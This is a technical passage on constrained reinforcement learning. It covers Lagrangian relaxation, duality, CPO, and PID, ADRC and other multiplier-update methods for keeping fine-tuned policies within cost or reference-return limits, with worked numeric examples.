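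Most of the proofs also assume that the reference policy's value is known. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) justifies this with the example of a company whose current strategy has a long record. Wu and colleagues show that in bandits, having to learn the default arm's value during the run does not change the order of the regret. A known reference value is the easiest assumption to satisfy in fine-tuning, because the engineer can run the frozen policy and average its returns. If the returns of single episodes have a standard deviation of 3, the average over a hundred episodes has a standard error of about 0.3.

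The new policies are harder to evaluate than the reference because deep reinforcement learning may change the policy after every step, and running a hundred test episodes for each version would take far longer than the training itself. Testing a candidate before it becomes the reference is practical because it happens only occasionally. Between these tests, a deep method has to rely on estimates of the return.

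## Constrained decision problems and Lagrangian relaxation

Since nobody can test every policy that appears during training, deep reinforcement-learning methods usually build the constraint into the training problem, using the standard framework of a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). The usual way to solve a CMDP is to penalize the agent for violating the constraint, with the penalty weighted by a Lagrange multiplier. The same mathematics applies whether the constraint limits wear on a machine or involves a reference policy.

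### The constrained problem

A CMDP adds a cost c(s,a) to each step, alongside the reward, and sets a limit d on the expected total cost:

maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d, where J_C(π) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …]

A problem can have several costs, each with its own limit. A requirement that some total be at least 9 has the same form, because it caps the negative of that total at −9. *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Altman, 1999) develops the theory for finite state spaces and then extends it to infinite ones.

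The constraint applies to an average over episodes and starting states. The essay *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives an example with two states, left and right, in which only the first step counts. Each step adds to a reward and to a second total, whose average must not be negative. An agent that starts on the left can stay, which adds 0 to both, or move right, which adds 1 to the reward and subtracts 1 from the second total. An agent that starts on the right adds 1 to both. If three-quarters of episodes start on the left, the best policy stays on the left in 2/3 of those episodes. The second total then averages −1/3 for left starts and 1 for right starts, which gives an overall average of 0 because left starts are three times as common. If every episode starts on the left, there are no right starts to offset the loss from moving, so the best policy always stays.

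In an ordinary Markov decision process, a single policy is best from every starting state, but in a CMDP the best policy can depend on how often each starting state occurs. A policy that satisfies its constraint in training can also violate it when the mix of starting states changes.

### A linear programme over visit frequencies

If the states and actions are few enough to list and the engineer knows the transition probabilities, a CMDP is a linear programme, which standard software can solve. The unknowns are the visit frequencies x(s,a), where x(s,a) is the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s, with a visit at step t counting as γᵗ. At γ = 0.9, an agent that never leaves one state and takes the first of two actions a quarter of the time has frequencies of 2.5 and 7.5 for the two actions.

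*Linear programming formulation* writes the problem in this way for costs alone. With a reward to maximise, it becomes:

maximise Σ x(s,a) r(s,a)

subject to Σ x(s,a) c(s,a) ≤ d

and Σₐ x(s′,a) = p₀(s′) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) x(s,a) for every state s′, with every x(s,a) ≥ 0

Here p₀ is the distribution of starting states and P(s′|s,a) is the probability of moving to s′ after taking action a in state s. The last line requires the visits to each state to equal the starts there plus the discounted arrivals. Dividing x(s,a) by the sum of x over all actions in s gives the policy's probability of choosing a in s. This policy depends only on the current state. *Denumerable Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Finite Approximations* shows that some policy of this kind is optimal for discounted problems, even when the number of states is countably infinite.

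The return is linear in the visit frequencies but not in the action probabilities. Suppose a robot earns 1 for opening a door and then walking through it. One policy always does both. Another never opens the door and would stand still in front of an open one. Averaging their action probabilities in each state gives a policy that opens the door half the time and then walks through half the time, so it earns 0.25 on average. Averaging their visit frequencies gives a policy that opens the door half the time and then always walks through, because only the first policy reaches the open door. It earns 0.5 on average, halfway between the original returns of 1 and 0. For any two policies, averaging the visit frequencies gives a policy whose return and cost are both halfway between theirs.

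The programme needs one unknown for every state-action pair, so it can't be used for the robot with 10¹⁷ rounded states. Requiring the policy to be deterministic makes even moderately sized problems hard. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* proves that checking whether any deterministic policy meets a set of constraints is NP-hard, which means that no efficient general algorithm is known.

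### The Lagrangian and its dual

Lagrangian relaxation replaces the limit with a charge. For one constraint, the Lagrangian is

L(π,λ) = J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

If a policy exceeds the limit, raising λ lowers L without bound. If it meets the limit, the lowest value of L is J(π), at λ = 0. The constrained problem is therefore the same as

max over π of min over λ ≥ 0 of L(π,λ)

The dual problem reverses the order. It fixes λ, finds the best policy for that λ, and then looks for the λ that makes the result smallest:

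min over λ ≥ 0 of g(λ), where g(λ) = max over π of L(π,λ)

The reversal helps because, at a fixed λ, the term λd is constant, so maximising L is an ordinary reinforcement-learning task with reward r − λc. The function g is also convex because it is the maximum of straight lines in λ, so any local minimum is a global minimum.

Let π* be the best policy within the limit and P* its return. The cost of π* is at most d, so L(π*,λ) is at least P* for every λ ≥ 0. Since g(λ) is at least L(π*,λ), it is an upper bound on P*, a result called weak duality. The lowest bound occurs at some λ*, and the duality gap is the amount by which that bound exceeds P*.

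If the gap is zero, then

P* = g(λ*) ≥ L(π*,λ*) = P* − λ*(J_C(π*) − d) ≥ P*

All the quantities in this chain must be equal, so λ*(J_C(π*) − d) = 0. This is complementary slackness: either the optimal policy's cost J_C(π*) equals the limit d, or the multiplier λ* is zero. The chain also shows that π* is one of the policies that maximise L at λ*.

### A worked example

A machine makes one decision per episode. "Fast" gives a return of 10 at a cost of 4, "slow" gives a return of 6 at no cost, and the average cost may not exceed 1. If the policy picks fast with probability p, the average return is 6 + 4p and the average cost is 4p. The limit allows p up to 0.25, so the best average return is 7.

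The Lagrangian is 6 + 4p − λ(4p − 1), which equals 6 + λ + 4p(1 − λ). The best p depends only on whether λ is below or above 1.

| λ | Policy that maximises L | Return | Cost | Upper bound g(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Always fast | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| 0.5 | Always fast | 10 | 4 | 8.5 |
| 1 | Any mixture | 6 to 10 | 0 to 4 | 7 |
| 1.5 | Always slow | 6 | 0 | 7.5 |
| 2 | Always slow | 6 | 0 | 8 |

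The lowest bound is 7, the same as the best return, so the duality gap is zero. The multiplier at that point is 1, which means the best return rises by one unit for each unit added to the cost limit. For example, raising the limit from 1 to 1.1 allows p = 0.275 and a return of 7.1. If the limit were 5, the machine could always run fast at a cost of 4, so the constraint would no longer restrict it and the multiplier would be zero.

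The best policy has to be random because, of the two deterministic policies, fast breaks the limit and slow earns only 6. The random policy meets the limit only on average, since a quarter of its episodes still have a cost of 4.

No value of λ selects this policy. The machine always runs fast if λ is below 1 and always runs slow if λ is above 1. At exactly 1, both actions are worth 6 after the penalty, so nothing in the objective steers a learning algorithm toward p = 0.25 rather than p = 1, which reaches four times the limit.

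Such ties are common. Every ordinary Markov decision process has an optimal deterministic policy, and fixing λ makes the Lagrangian problem an ordinary one. If only randomized policies solve the constrained problem, a deterministic policy must therefore tie with them at λ*. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) make this argument in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, using a monitoring task as an example. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, and as much of the rest as possible at a base between them. Depending on the weights on these two requirements, the best policy either returns to the base as often as possible or stays in one region forever, and both violate the requirements. When both weights equal 1, every policy is equally good.

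An entropy bonus like SAC's removes the tie. With an entropy weight α of 0.4, the machine picks each action in proportion to exp((reward − λ × cost)/α), and λ = 1.11 gives the fast action a probability of 0.25. But the average cost is sensitive to λ, falling from 2 at λ = 1 to about 0.5 at λ = 1.2. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) analyses a Lagrangian with this kind of entropy term.

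### When the duality gap is zero

The example has no duality gap. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the same is true of any CMDP with bounded rewards and costs in which some policy strictly satisfies every constraint (Slater's condition). In the example, slow does so because its cost is 0 and the limit is 1. Altman had already shown that, for countable state spaces, the linear programme and its dual have no gap under suitable conditions.

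The proof is based on how the best return changes with the limits. Averaging the visit frequencies of the best policies for two different limits gives a policy that earns the average of their returns and meets the average of their limits. The best return at the average limit is therefore at least the average of the two best returns. This makes the best return a concave function of the limit, which together with Slater's condition implies that the duality gap is zero. In the example, the best return rises from 6 at a limit of 0 to 10 at a limit of 4 and stays at 10 for higher limits.

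The result applies to limits on expected totals. Paternain and colleagues do not prove it for limits on the KL divergence between policies, although they think an extension is plausible. The result can fail when a constraint must hold in every environment within some range. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example where the duality gap disappears once the unknown transition probability is fixed at a single value.

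A neural network can represent only some policies, so mixtures of its policies may lie outside its range. Paternain and colleagues bound the resulting loss. Suppose that for every possible policy there is a setting of the network whose action probabilities differ from it by at most η in total in each state. The dual value of the network's problem is then at most P* and at least

P* − (B₀ + λB₁) · η/(1 − γ)

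where B₀ and B₁ are the largest reward and cost per step, and λ is the best multiplier for a slightly tighter constraint. With both B₀ and B₁ equal to 1, λ = 1, η = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the loss is at most 2, while the largest possible return is 100. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) reuses this bound for constraints that account for risk as well as the average, with an added assumption to close the gap.

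Real networks may not achieve an η nearly this small. Paternain and colleagues acknowledge that policy networks usually output only the mean of a distribution, and sometimes its variance. If fast and slow were continuous motor speeds, a policy that sampled from a single bell curve could not choose one speed a quarter of the time and the other the rest. It would often choose speeds in between, whose rewards and costs may be quite different.

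Their convergence result also assumes that the learning algorithm comes within a fixed margin of the best policy for every λ, which nobody can check for a deep network. They tested the effect in a grid world where the agent had to avoid an unsafe bridge with 99 per cent probability. When they computed the best path exactly for each λ, the gap effectively vanished. When they took only a single policy-gradient step each time, it shrank more slowly and only to near zero. Policies that treated groups of neighbouring squares as one had larger gaps, and the coarsest failed to learn the task.

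### Fixed penalties and adapting multipliers

Many methods subtract the cost, multiplied by a weight that the engineer chooses in advance. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, note that this is Lagrangian relaxation with a fixed multiplier. In an adaptive method, the engineer chooses the cost limit d, and training has to find the multiplier λ, which rises while the policy's cost exceeds d and falls while the cost is below d.

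A fixed weight sets how much reward offsets a unit of cost, so the resulting policy's cost depends on the scale of the rewards. Suppose the machine uses a fixed weight of 1.1 and so always runs slow. If the reward for fast rises from 10 to 12, fast is worth 12 − 4.4 = 7.6 after the penalty, and the machine switches to it entirely. Its cost rises from 0 to 4 with the same weight and limit. The constrained solution still picks fast a quarter of the time, now with an average reward of 7.5, and its multiplier rises to 1.5. In fine-tuning, the critic's estimates can change scale when online learning begins, so a weight that suited the old scale may not suit the new one.

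*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) shows this sensitivity in a simulated four-legged robot rewarded for running in a wide circle but constrained to stay within a narrower area. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot incurred very high costs, and with a weight of 5 it kept costs low but never learned to earn any reward.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, report similar trouble with fixed weights elsewhere in deep learning. In one task, a classifier had to give a certain class an average probability of at least 70 per cent. None of the fixed weights they tried came within a percentage point of the target, while an adapting multiplier came that close across a wide range of step sizes. They also describe a task that required half of a network's parameters to be zero, in which finding an acceptable fixed weight took seven full training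 runs.

In some problems, no fixed weight makes the constrained solution a minimiser of the penalised problem, even one tied with others. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of minimising cos x between 0 and 90 degrees while keeping sin x below a limit. For a limit of 0.5, the solution is 30 degrees, but for every weight the penalised problem has its minimum at 0 degrees, at 90 degrees, or at both. The duality gap is 0.37. An adapting multiplier did reach the solution in their tests, provided they damped its updates strongly enough. In a CMDP with unrestricted policies, the constrained solution is always among the tied optima at λ*, but this is not guaranteed for a network that cannot represent mixtures.

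Paternain and colleagues describe the constrained and penalised problems as equivalent because both trace out the same best trade-offs between reward and cost. The same four researchers qualified this two years later in the monitoring paper, noting that the two problems have the same optimal value at λ*, but maximising the penalised reward may not yield a policy that meets the constraint. A fixed weight is still reasonable for a soft preference with no definite limit, as Ramirez and colleagues accept. For a requirement such as "no worse than the reference", a limit is easier to state and check than a weight, though changing the multiplier during training introduces instability.

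### Constrained Policy Optimization

Achiam and colleagues' algorithm, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), keeps the constraint inside every update. It collects episodes with the current policy π_k and then looks for the new policy that solves

maximise the average of A(s,a)

subject to J_C(π_k) + (average of A_C(s,a))/(1 − γ) ≤ d and average KL divergence from π_k ≤ δ

Here A_C is the advantage for costs, and the averages are over the states π_k visited and the actions the new policy would take in them. The KL limit defines a trust region, the set of policies close enough to π_k for these estimates to be useful.

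For a neural network policy, CPO uses linear approximations of the objective and cost constraints and a quadratic approximation of the KL divergence. It solves the simplified problem through its dual, which has one variable for each cost constraint and one for the trust region, so it computes the multipliers afresh at every update. CPO then shortens the step until the new policy meets the constraints according to estimates from sampled data. If no policy in the trust region meets them, CPO takes a step aimed only at reducing the cost.

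In the fast/slow example, this procedure finds the random policy. If p is the parameter, δ = 0.01 and p starts at 0.10, the trust region lets p rise to 0.14, 0.19 and 0.248 in three updates. The fourth update would overshoot 0.25, but the cost constraint stops it there. No tie arises because each update includes the cost limit.

The estimates are exact here because the machine's choice does not affect later states. In most tasks it does, and the new policy will visit states that π_k rarely saw. Achiam and colleagues prove a bound on the resulting error:

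J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γM/(1 − γ)²

M is the largest average cost advantage, positive or negative, that the new policy has in any state. A matching bound limits how far the return can fall in one update, provided that π_k was within the cost limit. In the experiments, γ = 0.995 and δ = 0.01, so the factor multiplying M is about 5,600. An unsafe state cost 1 per step, so the discounted total cost could not exceed 200 anyway, and the bound is useful only if M is below about 0.036. Because the factor is proportional to the square root of the trust-region size δ, reducing it to 1 would require a δ about 32 million times smaller.

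Achiam and colleagues also derive an update that penalizes divergence between policies and never lowers the return or breaks the constraint. They consider its steps too small for practical use, so CPO uses the trust region instead. The practical version does not guarantee even the weaker bound, because it uses sampled advantages and simplified constraints. The check at the end of each update relies on the same imperfect estimates. In most tasks, they leave a margin by adding to the cost the predicted probability of soon entering an unsafe state.

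In experiments with a point mass, the four-legged robot and a simple humanoid, CPO kept the constrained cost close to its limit, while a method that carried its multiplier over from one update to the next often corrected too much or too little. CPO also stayed nearly within the true cost limit without the added margin. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020) later addressed the updates that have no feasible solution. Its method improves the reward and uses a projection to satisfy the constraint, and it matched or exceeded the results of earlier methods.

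CPO's bound on the return is also limited for fine-tuning because it compares each policy only with the one before it. Small losses can add up: a policy that lost 1 per cent of its return at every update would retain only 37 per cent after a hundred updates. Preventing this requires a constraint defined by a fixed policy or a fixed level of return.

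## How the multiplier behaves during training

Unlike CPO, most deep methods keep a single multiplier and adjust it a little each time they measure the cost. The standard rule, dual ascent, is

λ ← max(0, λ + β(J_C(π) − d))

where β is a step size. The change in λ is proportional to the gap between the cost and the limit, and λ never becomes negative. If π is the best policy for the current λ, each small step also moves λ towards the minimum of the upper bound g(λ). But even if λ gets close to λ*, the policy may not settle.

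### Dual ascent on the fast/slow problem

The best policy for the fast/slow machine runs it fast a quarter of the time, and λ* is 1. Suppose λ starts at 0, β is 0.1, and the machine adopts the best policy for the current λ before each update. When the two actions tie, it runs slow.

| Updates so far | λ | Best policy | Cost | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Always fast | 4 | +0.3 |
| 1 | 0.3 | Always fast | 4 | +0.3 |
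| 2 | 0.6 | Always fast | 4 | +0.3 |
| 3 | 0.9 | Always fast | 4 | +0.3 |
| 4 | 1.2 | Always slow | 0 | −0.1 |
| 5 | 1.1 | Always slow | 0 | −0.1 |
| 6 | 1.0 | Always slow (tie) | 0 | −0.1 |
| 7 | 0.9 | Always fast | 4 | +0.3 |

From here λ repeats the cycle 0.9, 1.2, 1.1, 1.0. The machine runs fast in one of every four rounds, which is the optimal share, but none of the individual policies is optimal.

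The share of fast choices approaches the correct value because λ accumulates the violations. Each update adds β times the violation to λ, so after K updates the average violation is at most (λ_K − λ₀)/(βK). After 100 updates, λ is 1.2 and the policy has chosen fast 28 per cent of the time, so the average violation is 1.2/(0.1 × 100) = 0.12. After 1,000 updates, it is 0.012. The same bound holds in any problem where λ stays bounded.

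A smaller step size doesn't stop the machine from switching between fast and slow. At β = 0.01, λ stays closer to 1 once it gets there, but the machine runs fast for 34 rounds instead of four before it first runs slow.

### Deploying a single policy

Deploying the latest policy when training stops gives either a policy that reaches four times the limit or one that gets a reward of 6 instead of 7. Averaging the multipliers doesn't help, because their average over a cycle is 1.05, and the best policy for that value is always slow. Keeping all the policies and drawing one at random for each episode meets the limit on average. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' state-augmented method instead gives the policy the multiplier as an input and keeps updating the multiplier after deployment.

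In *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025) prove a guarantee for the random mixture of policies from all training rounds. Their method trains on a fixed dataset while a bandit algorithm chooses λ from a few preset values. Storing every policy would take too much memory, so in practice they return only the last one. That policy kept its average cost within a tight limit in all eight of their main tasks.

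The last policy can perform this well because a network trained for only a few steps per round never reaches the extreme policy for any one λ. In one test, a simulated drone earns reward for circling inside a safe region. Five fixed multipliers between 0 and 5 gave costs of 2.27, 2.21, 1.88, 0.08 and 0 times the limit, so the cost jumped between neighbouring multipliers much as it does in the fast/slow problem. Switching among the five during training produced a policy with a cost of 0.85 times the limit and a reward between those of the policies on either side of the jump. This result is encouraging, but the theorem doesn't cover it, so an engineer has to test the particular policy before deploying it.

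### Reward Constrained Policy Optimization

*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) trains an ordinary actor-critic method on the penalised reward r − λc. When λ changes, every critic estimate that includes future costs is out of date. SAC-Lag, a common Lagrangian version of SAC, avoids this by training separate critics for reward and cost and combining them as Q − λQ_C.

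In Tessler and colleagues' method, the critic learns fastest, the actor more slowly and the multiplier λ slowest of all. The policy and λ are therefore almost constant while the critic learns, and the critic has almost converged on the actor's slower timescale. The proof needs step sizes that shrink at different rates, such as k^−0.6 for the critic, k^−0.8 for the actor and 1/k for the multiplier at update k. With these rates, the critic's step size would be about 250 times the multiplier's after a million updates.

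The theorem guarantees convergence to a policy that satisfies the constraint if every local minimum of the cost is within the limit. Otherwise, the policy could get stuck at a local minimum above the limit while λ rose forever. Nobody can check this condition for a large network, and the theorem doesn't guarantee the highest return among the policies within the limit.

The argument also relies on the trained policy changing smoothly with λ. In the fast/slow problem, the policy jumps at λ = 1. With shrinking step sizes, λ would converge to 1, but the machine would keep switching between fast and slow.

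These statements concern the limit of infinitely many updates. *Finite-Time Analysis of Three-Timescale Constrained Actor-Critic and Constrained Natural Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2023) derives how much data such methods need, but only for critics that are weighted sums of fixed features, not for deep networks.

### Policy updates per multiplier update

With fixed step sizes, an engineer can slow the multiplier down by making several policy updates for each change in λ. For example, suppose gradient steps update p, the machine's probability of running fast. The slope of the Lagrangian in p is 4(1 − λ), so with a step size of 0.05 each policy update adds 0.2(1 − λ) to p. Training starts at p = 0.5 and λ = 1, with β = 0.1 as before.

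| Policy updates per multiplier update | Range of p | Multiplier updates per cycle | Policy updates per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 22 | 22 |
| 10 | 0 to 0.5 | 7 | about 70 |
| 100 | 0 to 1 | 4 | 400 |

None of the three settles at 0.25. With 100 policy updates between changes to λ, the policy has time to reach an extreme, which brings back the switching in the first table. A slow multiplier is better for convergence proofs, but here it makes each period of violation last longer.

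Chemingui and colleagues' theorem assumes that the policy trains almost to completion in every round. In practice, they found that a few updates per round were enough, and their main experiments use 10. Their policies never act in the environment during training, so the experiments don't measure how using so few updates affects constraint violations during online training.

### Proportional-integral-derivative control

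With one policy update per multiplier update, p falls to the right value, 0.25, after five updates. But the cost was above the limit until then, so λ has risen to 1.35 and keeps pushing p down. p reaches zero by the time λ falls back to 1.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognised this as a familiar problem in control engineering. Dual ascent is integral control, which responds only to the sum of past errors. They added the other two terms of a standard PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller:

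λ = max(0, K_P × violation + K_I × sum of violations + K_D × recent rise in cost)

The proportional term responds to the current violation and becomes zero when the violation ends. The derivative term responds to a rising cost before the cost far exceeds the limit. Adding a proportional term to the example, with K_P = 0.5 and K_D still zero, gives the following values of p.

| Updates | Dual ascent | With proportional term |
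|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| 15 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| 20 | 0.48 | 0.25 |

The policy now settles on the correct mixture. This works only because p changes gradually and the exact cost is known. If p still jumped to its best value for each λ, it could never settle at 0.25.

Stooke and colleagues reported the best results at the time on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with hazards. They also made the method less sensitive to the relative scales of reward and cost.

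Later comparisons disagree about how much PID control helps. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists results for HASARD, a benchmark of first-person video-game tasks, where PID control earned more reward than dual ascent in all 18 settings. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference even after considerable tuning. In its car navigation task, PID control lowered the mean cost from 16.7 to 13.7 but raised the 99th-percentile cost from 64 to 83.

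*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) reports mixed results for PID control. In Hopper, PID control raised the return from 607 to 1,579 within the cost limit. In PointGoal, where a simple robot must reach a target without entering hazards, it lowered the return from 21.8 to 6.4 and slightly increased the cost. A likely reason is that the three gains need different values in different tasks.

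### ADRC

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) borrows active disturbance rejection control, another technique from control engineering. It replaces the fixed limit with a target that starts at the policy's current cost and moves smoothly to the limit. If the cost starts at 60 and is steady, the limit is 25 and the tightening speed is 0.1, the target is about 51 after 10 time units, 39 after 20 and 26 after 50. The multiplier responds to the gap between the cost and this target, so it doesn't surge at the start.

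The method also has an observer, which keeps a running estimate of the changes in cost that the multiplier does not explain so that the controller can compensate for them. The full update is PID control of the gap to the moving target, with gains that depend on how quickly the observer adapts. The algorithm sets that speed from measured costs, which removes some of the tuning.

The table gives the percentage of training in which the cost was over the limit. TRPO is a trust-region method and DDPG is a predecessor of TD3.

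| Algorithm and task | Dual ascent | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO, RacecarGoal | 64 | 49 | 34 |
| PPO, CarPush | 68 | 62 | 42 |
| TD3, CarPush | 81 | 70 | 41 |
| DDPG, RacecarGoal | 71 | 72 | 68 |

The abstract's figure of up to 74 per cent fewer violations is a best case. The method made little difference with DDPG on RacecarGoal, and in several settings the violation rates varied widely between runs. Even in the good results, the policy was over its limit for a third of training or more.

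Much of the benefit seems to come from the moving target. In an ablation with PPO on RacecarGoal, the full method exceeded the limit 33 per cent of the time, and removing the target raised this to 65 per cent. The target was designed for policies that start far above the limit, and it lets them violate the limit for a while. For a pretrained policy that starts below the limit, the same formula would let the permitted cost rise only gradually, which might suit fine-tuning better.

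### Quadratic penalties

An augmented Lagrangian also subtracts a penalty proportional to the square of the violation. For the machine, with v = 4p − 1 as the violation and ρ as the penalty's weight, the objective near the limit becomes

7 + v − λv − (ρ/2)v²

At λ = 1 the linear terms in v cancel, and the squared term leaves v = 0 as the only maximum, which breaks the tie. With ρ = 1, training can start at λ = 0, where the best policy has v = 1, or p = 0.5. The multiplier update then adds ρv = 1, which brings λ to 1, and the best policy in the second round has p = 0.25. Two rounds of policy training solve the problem. However, the square of an average cost is not a sum of per-step rewards, so finding the best policy in each round is no longer an ordinary reinforcement-learning task.

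In *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) use this penalty for a constraint that must hold in every state. A neural network outputs a multiplier for each state, so correcting the multiplier in one state also changes those of similar states. They compute the target max(0, λ(s) + ρ × violation) for each sampled state and fit the network to those targets, instead of taking a gradient step on the violation. They update the policy 200 times between rounds of fitting and increase ρ by 1 per cent whenever the violations are too large.

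Learning curves on eight simulated tasks show that their method had the best combination of return and cost among the methods they compared. Replacing the fitted targets with gradient steps brought back more of the oscillation. The convergence proof assumes that the return is a concave function of the policy, which was false for the robot at the door. Concavity means that the average of two policies has a return at least as high as the average of their returns.

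*CSPO* adjusts the penalty according to how strongly the policy's parameters affect the cost. The more a small change in the parameters changes the cost, the smaller the correction. For the machine at p = 1, the violation is 3 and the cost changes by 4 per unit of p, so the full correction lowers p by 3/4, to 0.25. Belouadah and colleagues remove only a fraction of the violation at a time because their estimates are noisy. In PointGoal, their method earned 23.8 at a cost of 23.7, compared with 21.8 at a cost of 22.0 for dual ascent.

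### Structural dual adaptation

Yu and colleagues drop the running total. They start with the λ that minimises the Lagrangian for a fixed policy, which is zero if the cost is under the limit and the largest allowed value if it is over. A machine that alternated between setting λ this way and switching to its best policy for that λ would run fast every other round, at an average cost of 2, twice the limit. Dual ascent avoids this by changing λ gradually, but as a result it reacts late.

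Structural dual adaptation computes λ directly from the latest batch of episodes, as the solution of

λ = b(c̄ + m(λ) − d)

kept between zero and a maximum. Here c̄ is the average cost, b is a constant, and m(λ) is a second average that gives more weight to episodes with a high penalised return. If every episode costs the same, m equals c̄. With b = 0.1 and a limit of 25, λ is zero up to a cost of 12.5, then rises to 1.5 at a cost of 20 and 2.5 at the limit. The penalty therefore begins before any violation, and λ changes smoothly as the cost crosses the limit.

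The table compares this method with dual ascent, using PPO on two simulated walking robots.

| | Ant, dual ascent | Ant, structural | Walker2d, dual ascent | Walker2d, structural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updates over the limit | 38.7% | 6.7% | 41.7% | 13.0% |
| Average overshoot | 3.25 | 0.18 | 4.90 | 1.41 |
| Average change in λ per update | 0.0075 | 0.0865 | 0.0115 | 0.1154 |

The multiplier moved about ten times as much per update, which made the cost steadier. Final returns were about the same on Ant (3,200 versus 3,206) and somewhat higher on Walker2d.

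An early penalty could produce part of this gain simply by keeping the target cost below the limit. To test this, Yu and colleagues ran a version that starts penalising at the same cost but replaces the current average cost, c̄, in the formula with a constant. This version exceeded the limit in 24.8 per cent of updates on Ant, so responding to c̄ contributes to the gain.

Without a running total, however, the final cost may not equal the limit. If a task needed λ = 4 to hold the cost at 25, the formula above would give only 2.5 at that cost, and the cost would settle above the limit. A larger b reduces the possible violation but loosens the bound on lost reward. The method reaches the exact constrained optimum only if b has a value that depends on the unknown λ*. The convergence proof covers policies stored as tables and requires that λ not react too strongly to changes in the policy.

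### The multiplier mismatch in offline-to-online learning

Another difficulty is that the multiplier from a policy's offline pretraining may be useless online. *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2024) measured this in BallCircle, where a ball earns reward for moving around a circle while staying inside a boundary. The offline method BEAR-Lag ended with a multiplier of about 1,500, while online training with SAC-Lag needed only about 0.65.

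Dual ascent would correct such an error slowly. With a cost of zero, a limit of 20 and a step size of 0.01, λ falls by 0.2 per update, so it takes about 7,500 updates to fall from 1,500 to zero, while fine-tuning in BallCircle lasted 500 updates. Starting from zero can set λ too low. In Chen and colleagues' test, it led to large violations and slower learning than starting from 0.65, a value they had found by experiment.

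The remedy is a PID controller that adjusts its own gains as well as the multiplier. The proportional and integral gains grow when the recent average cost is above the limit and shrink when it is below. The derivative gain grows when the cost fluctuates. Each gain stays between a tenth and ten times its starting value. Every task used the same settings. With ordinary PID control, the cost fluctuated more and often went well over the limit.

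The controller is half of the method, which is called Marvel. Before fine-tuning, Marvel also re-evaluates the reward and cost critics on the offline data, much as Luo and colleagues re-evaluated theirs. The table gives return and cost after 100 updates, each using three new episodes. "Warm start" means fine-tuning the policy and critics as they are, with the same adaptive controller.

| | Offline policy | Warm start | Marvel |
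|---|---|---|---|
| BallCircle | 166 / 11 | 55 / 0 | 580 / 19 |
| CarCircle | 265 / 14 | 73 / 71 | 331 / 19 |
| CarRun | 544 / 72 | 384 / 64 | 538 / 17 |

Since both methods control the multiplier in the same way, the poor warm-start results come from the critics. In BallCircle, the uncorrected cost critic assigned high costs to unfamiliar actions, so the policy kept its cost at zero and lost two-thirds of its return. Correcting the critics without the adaptive controller also worked poorly, because the policy explored more and dual ascent was slow to reduce the cost.

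Marvel can still exceed the cost limit before it reaches a better policy. Chen and colleagues also started CarRun from a BEAR-Lag policy with a cost of 17, under the limit of 20. After 100 updates the policy's cost was 60. After 500 it was 19.2, and its return was nearly twice the original.

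## Constraining the return directly

The most literal way to prevent a regression is to put the requirement into the training problem:

maximise J(π) subject to J(π) ≥ J(π_ref)

The constraint doesn't change the solution. As long as the network can represent the reference policy, the best available policy is at least as good as the reference, so it meets the requirement anyway. The Lagrangian is

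L(π,λ) = J(π) + λ(J(π) − J(π_ref)) = (1 + λ)J(π) − λJ(π_ref)

The last term does not depend on π, and 1 + λ is positive, so the same policy maximises both L and J for every λ. If J* is the highest possible return, the upper bound g(λ) is J* + λ(J* − J(π_ref)). When the reference can be improved, J* is greater than J(π_ref), so the bound is lowest at λ = 0.

λ can rise during training, while the policy is not yet optimal. Suppose the reference has a return of 10, the policy's return has fallen to 8, and the multiplier's step size is 0.1. Then λ rises by 0.2 per update and reaches 1 after five updates. The gradient of L is now twice the gradient of J and points in the same direction, so the effect is the same as doubling the policy's step size. Most of that effect disappears with Adam, a common optimiser that divides each gradient by a running measure of its size. If the critic is wrong about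 which actions are good, larger steps make the policy worse faster.

SAC's objective has a second term, the entropy bonus, so the multiplier does change the policy, but it can make it worse. In the earlier example of a critic that overestimates action B, SAC with α = 2 chose the good action A 27 per cent of the time, for a true value of 5.6. Setting λ = 1 doubles the weight on the critic's estimates relative to the entropy, which reduces the share of A to 12 per cent and the true value to 4.7. Because the measured return is too low, λ rises, and the policy follows the faulty critic more closely until new data correct the critic.

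A return constraint can guide learning only if the objective includes something besides the return J. If the objective is return alone, an engineer has to restrict the policy updates or choose which policy acts, as conservative exploration does when it falls back on the reference policy.

### Adding style to a working policy

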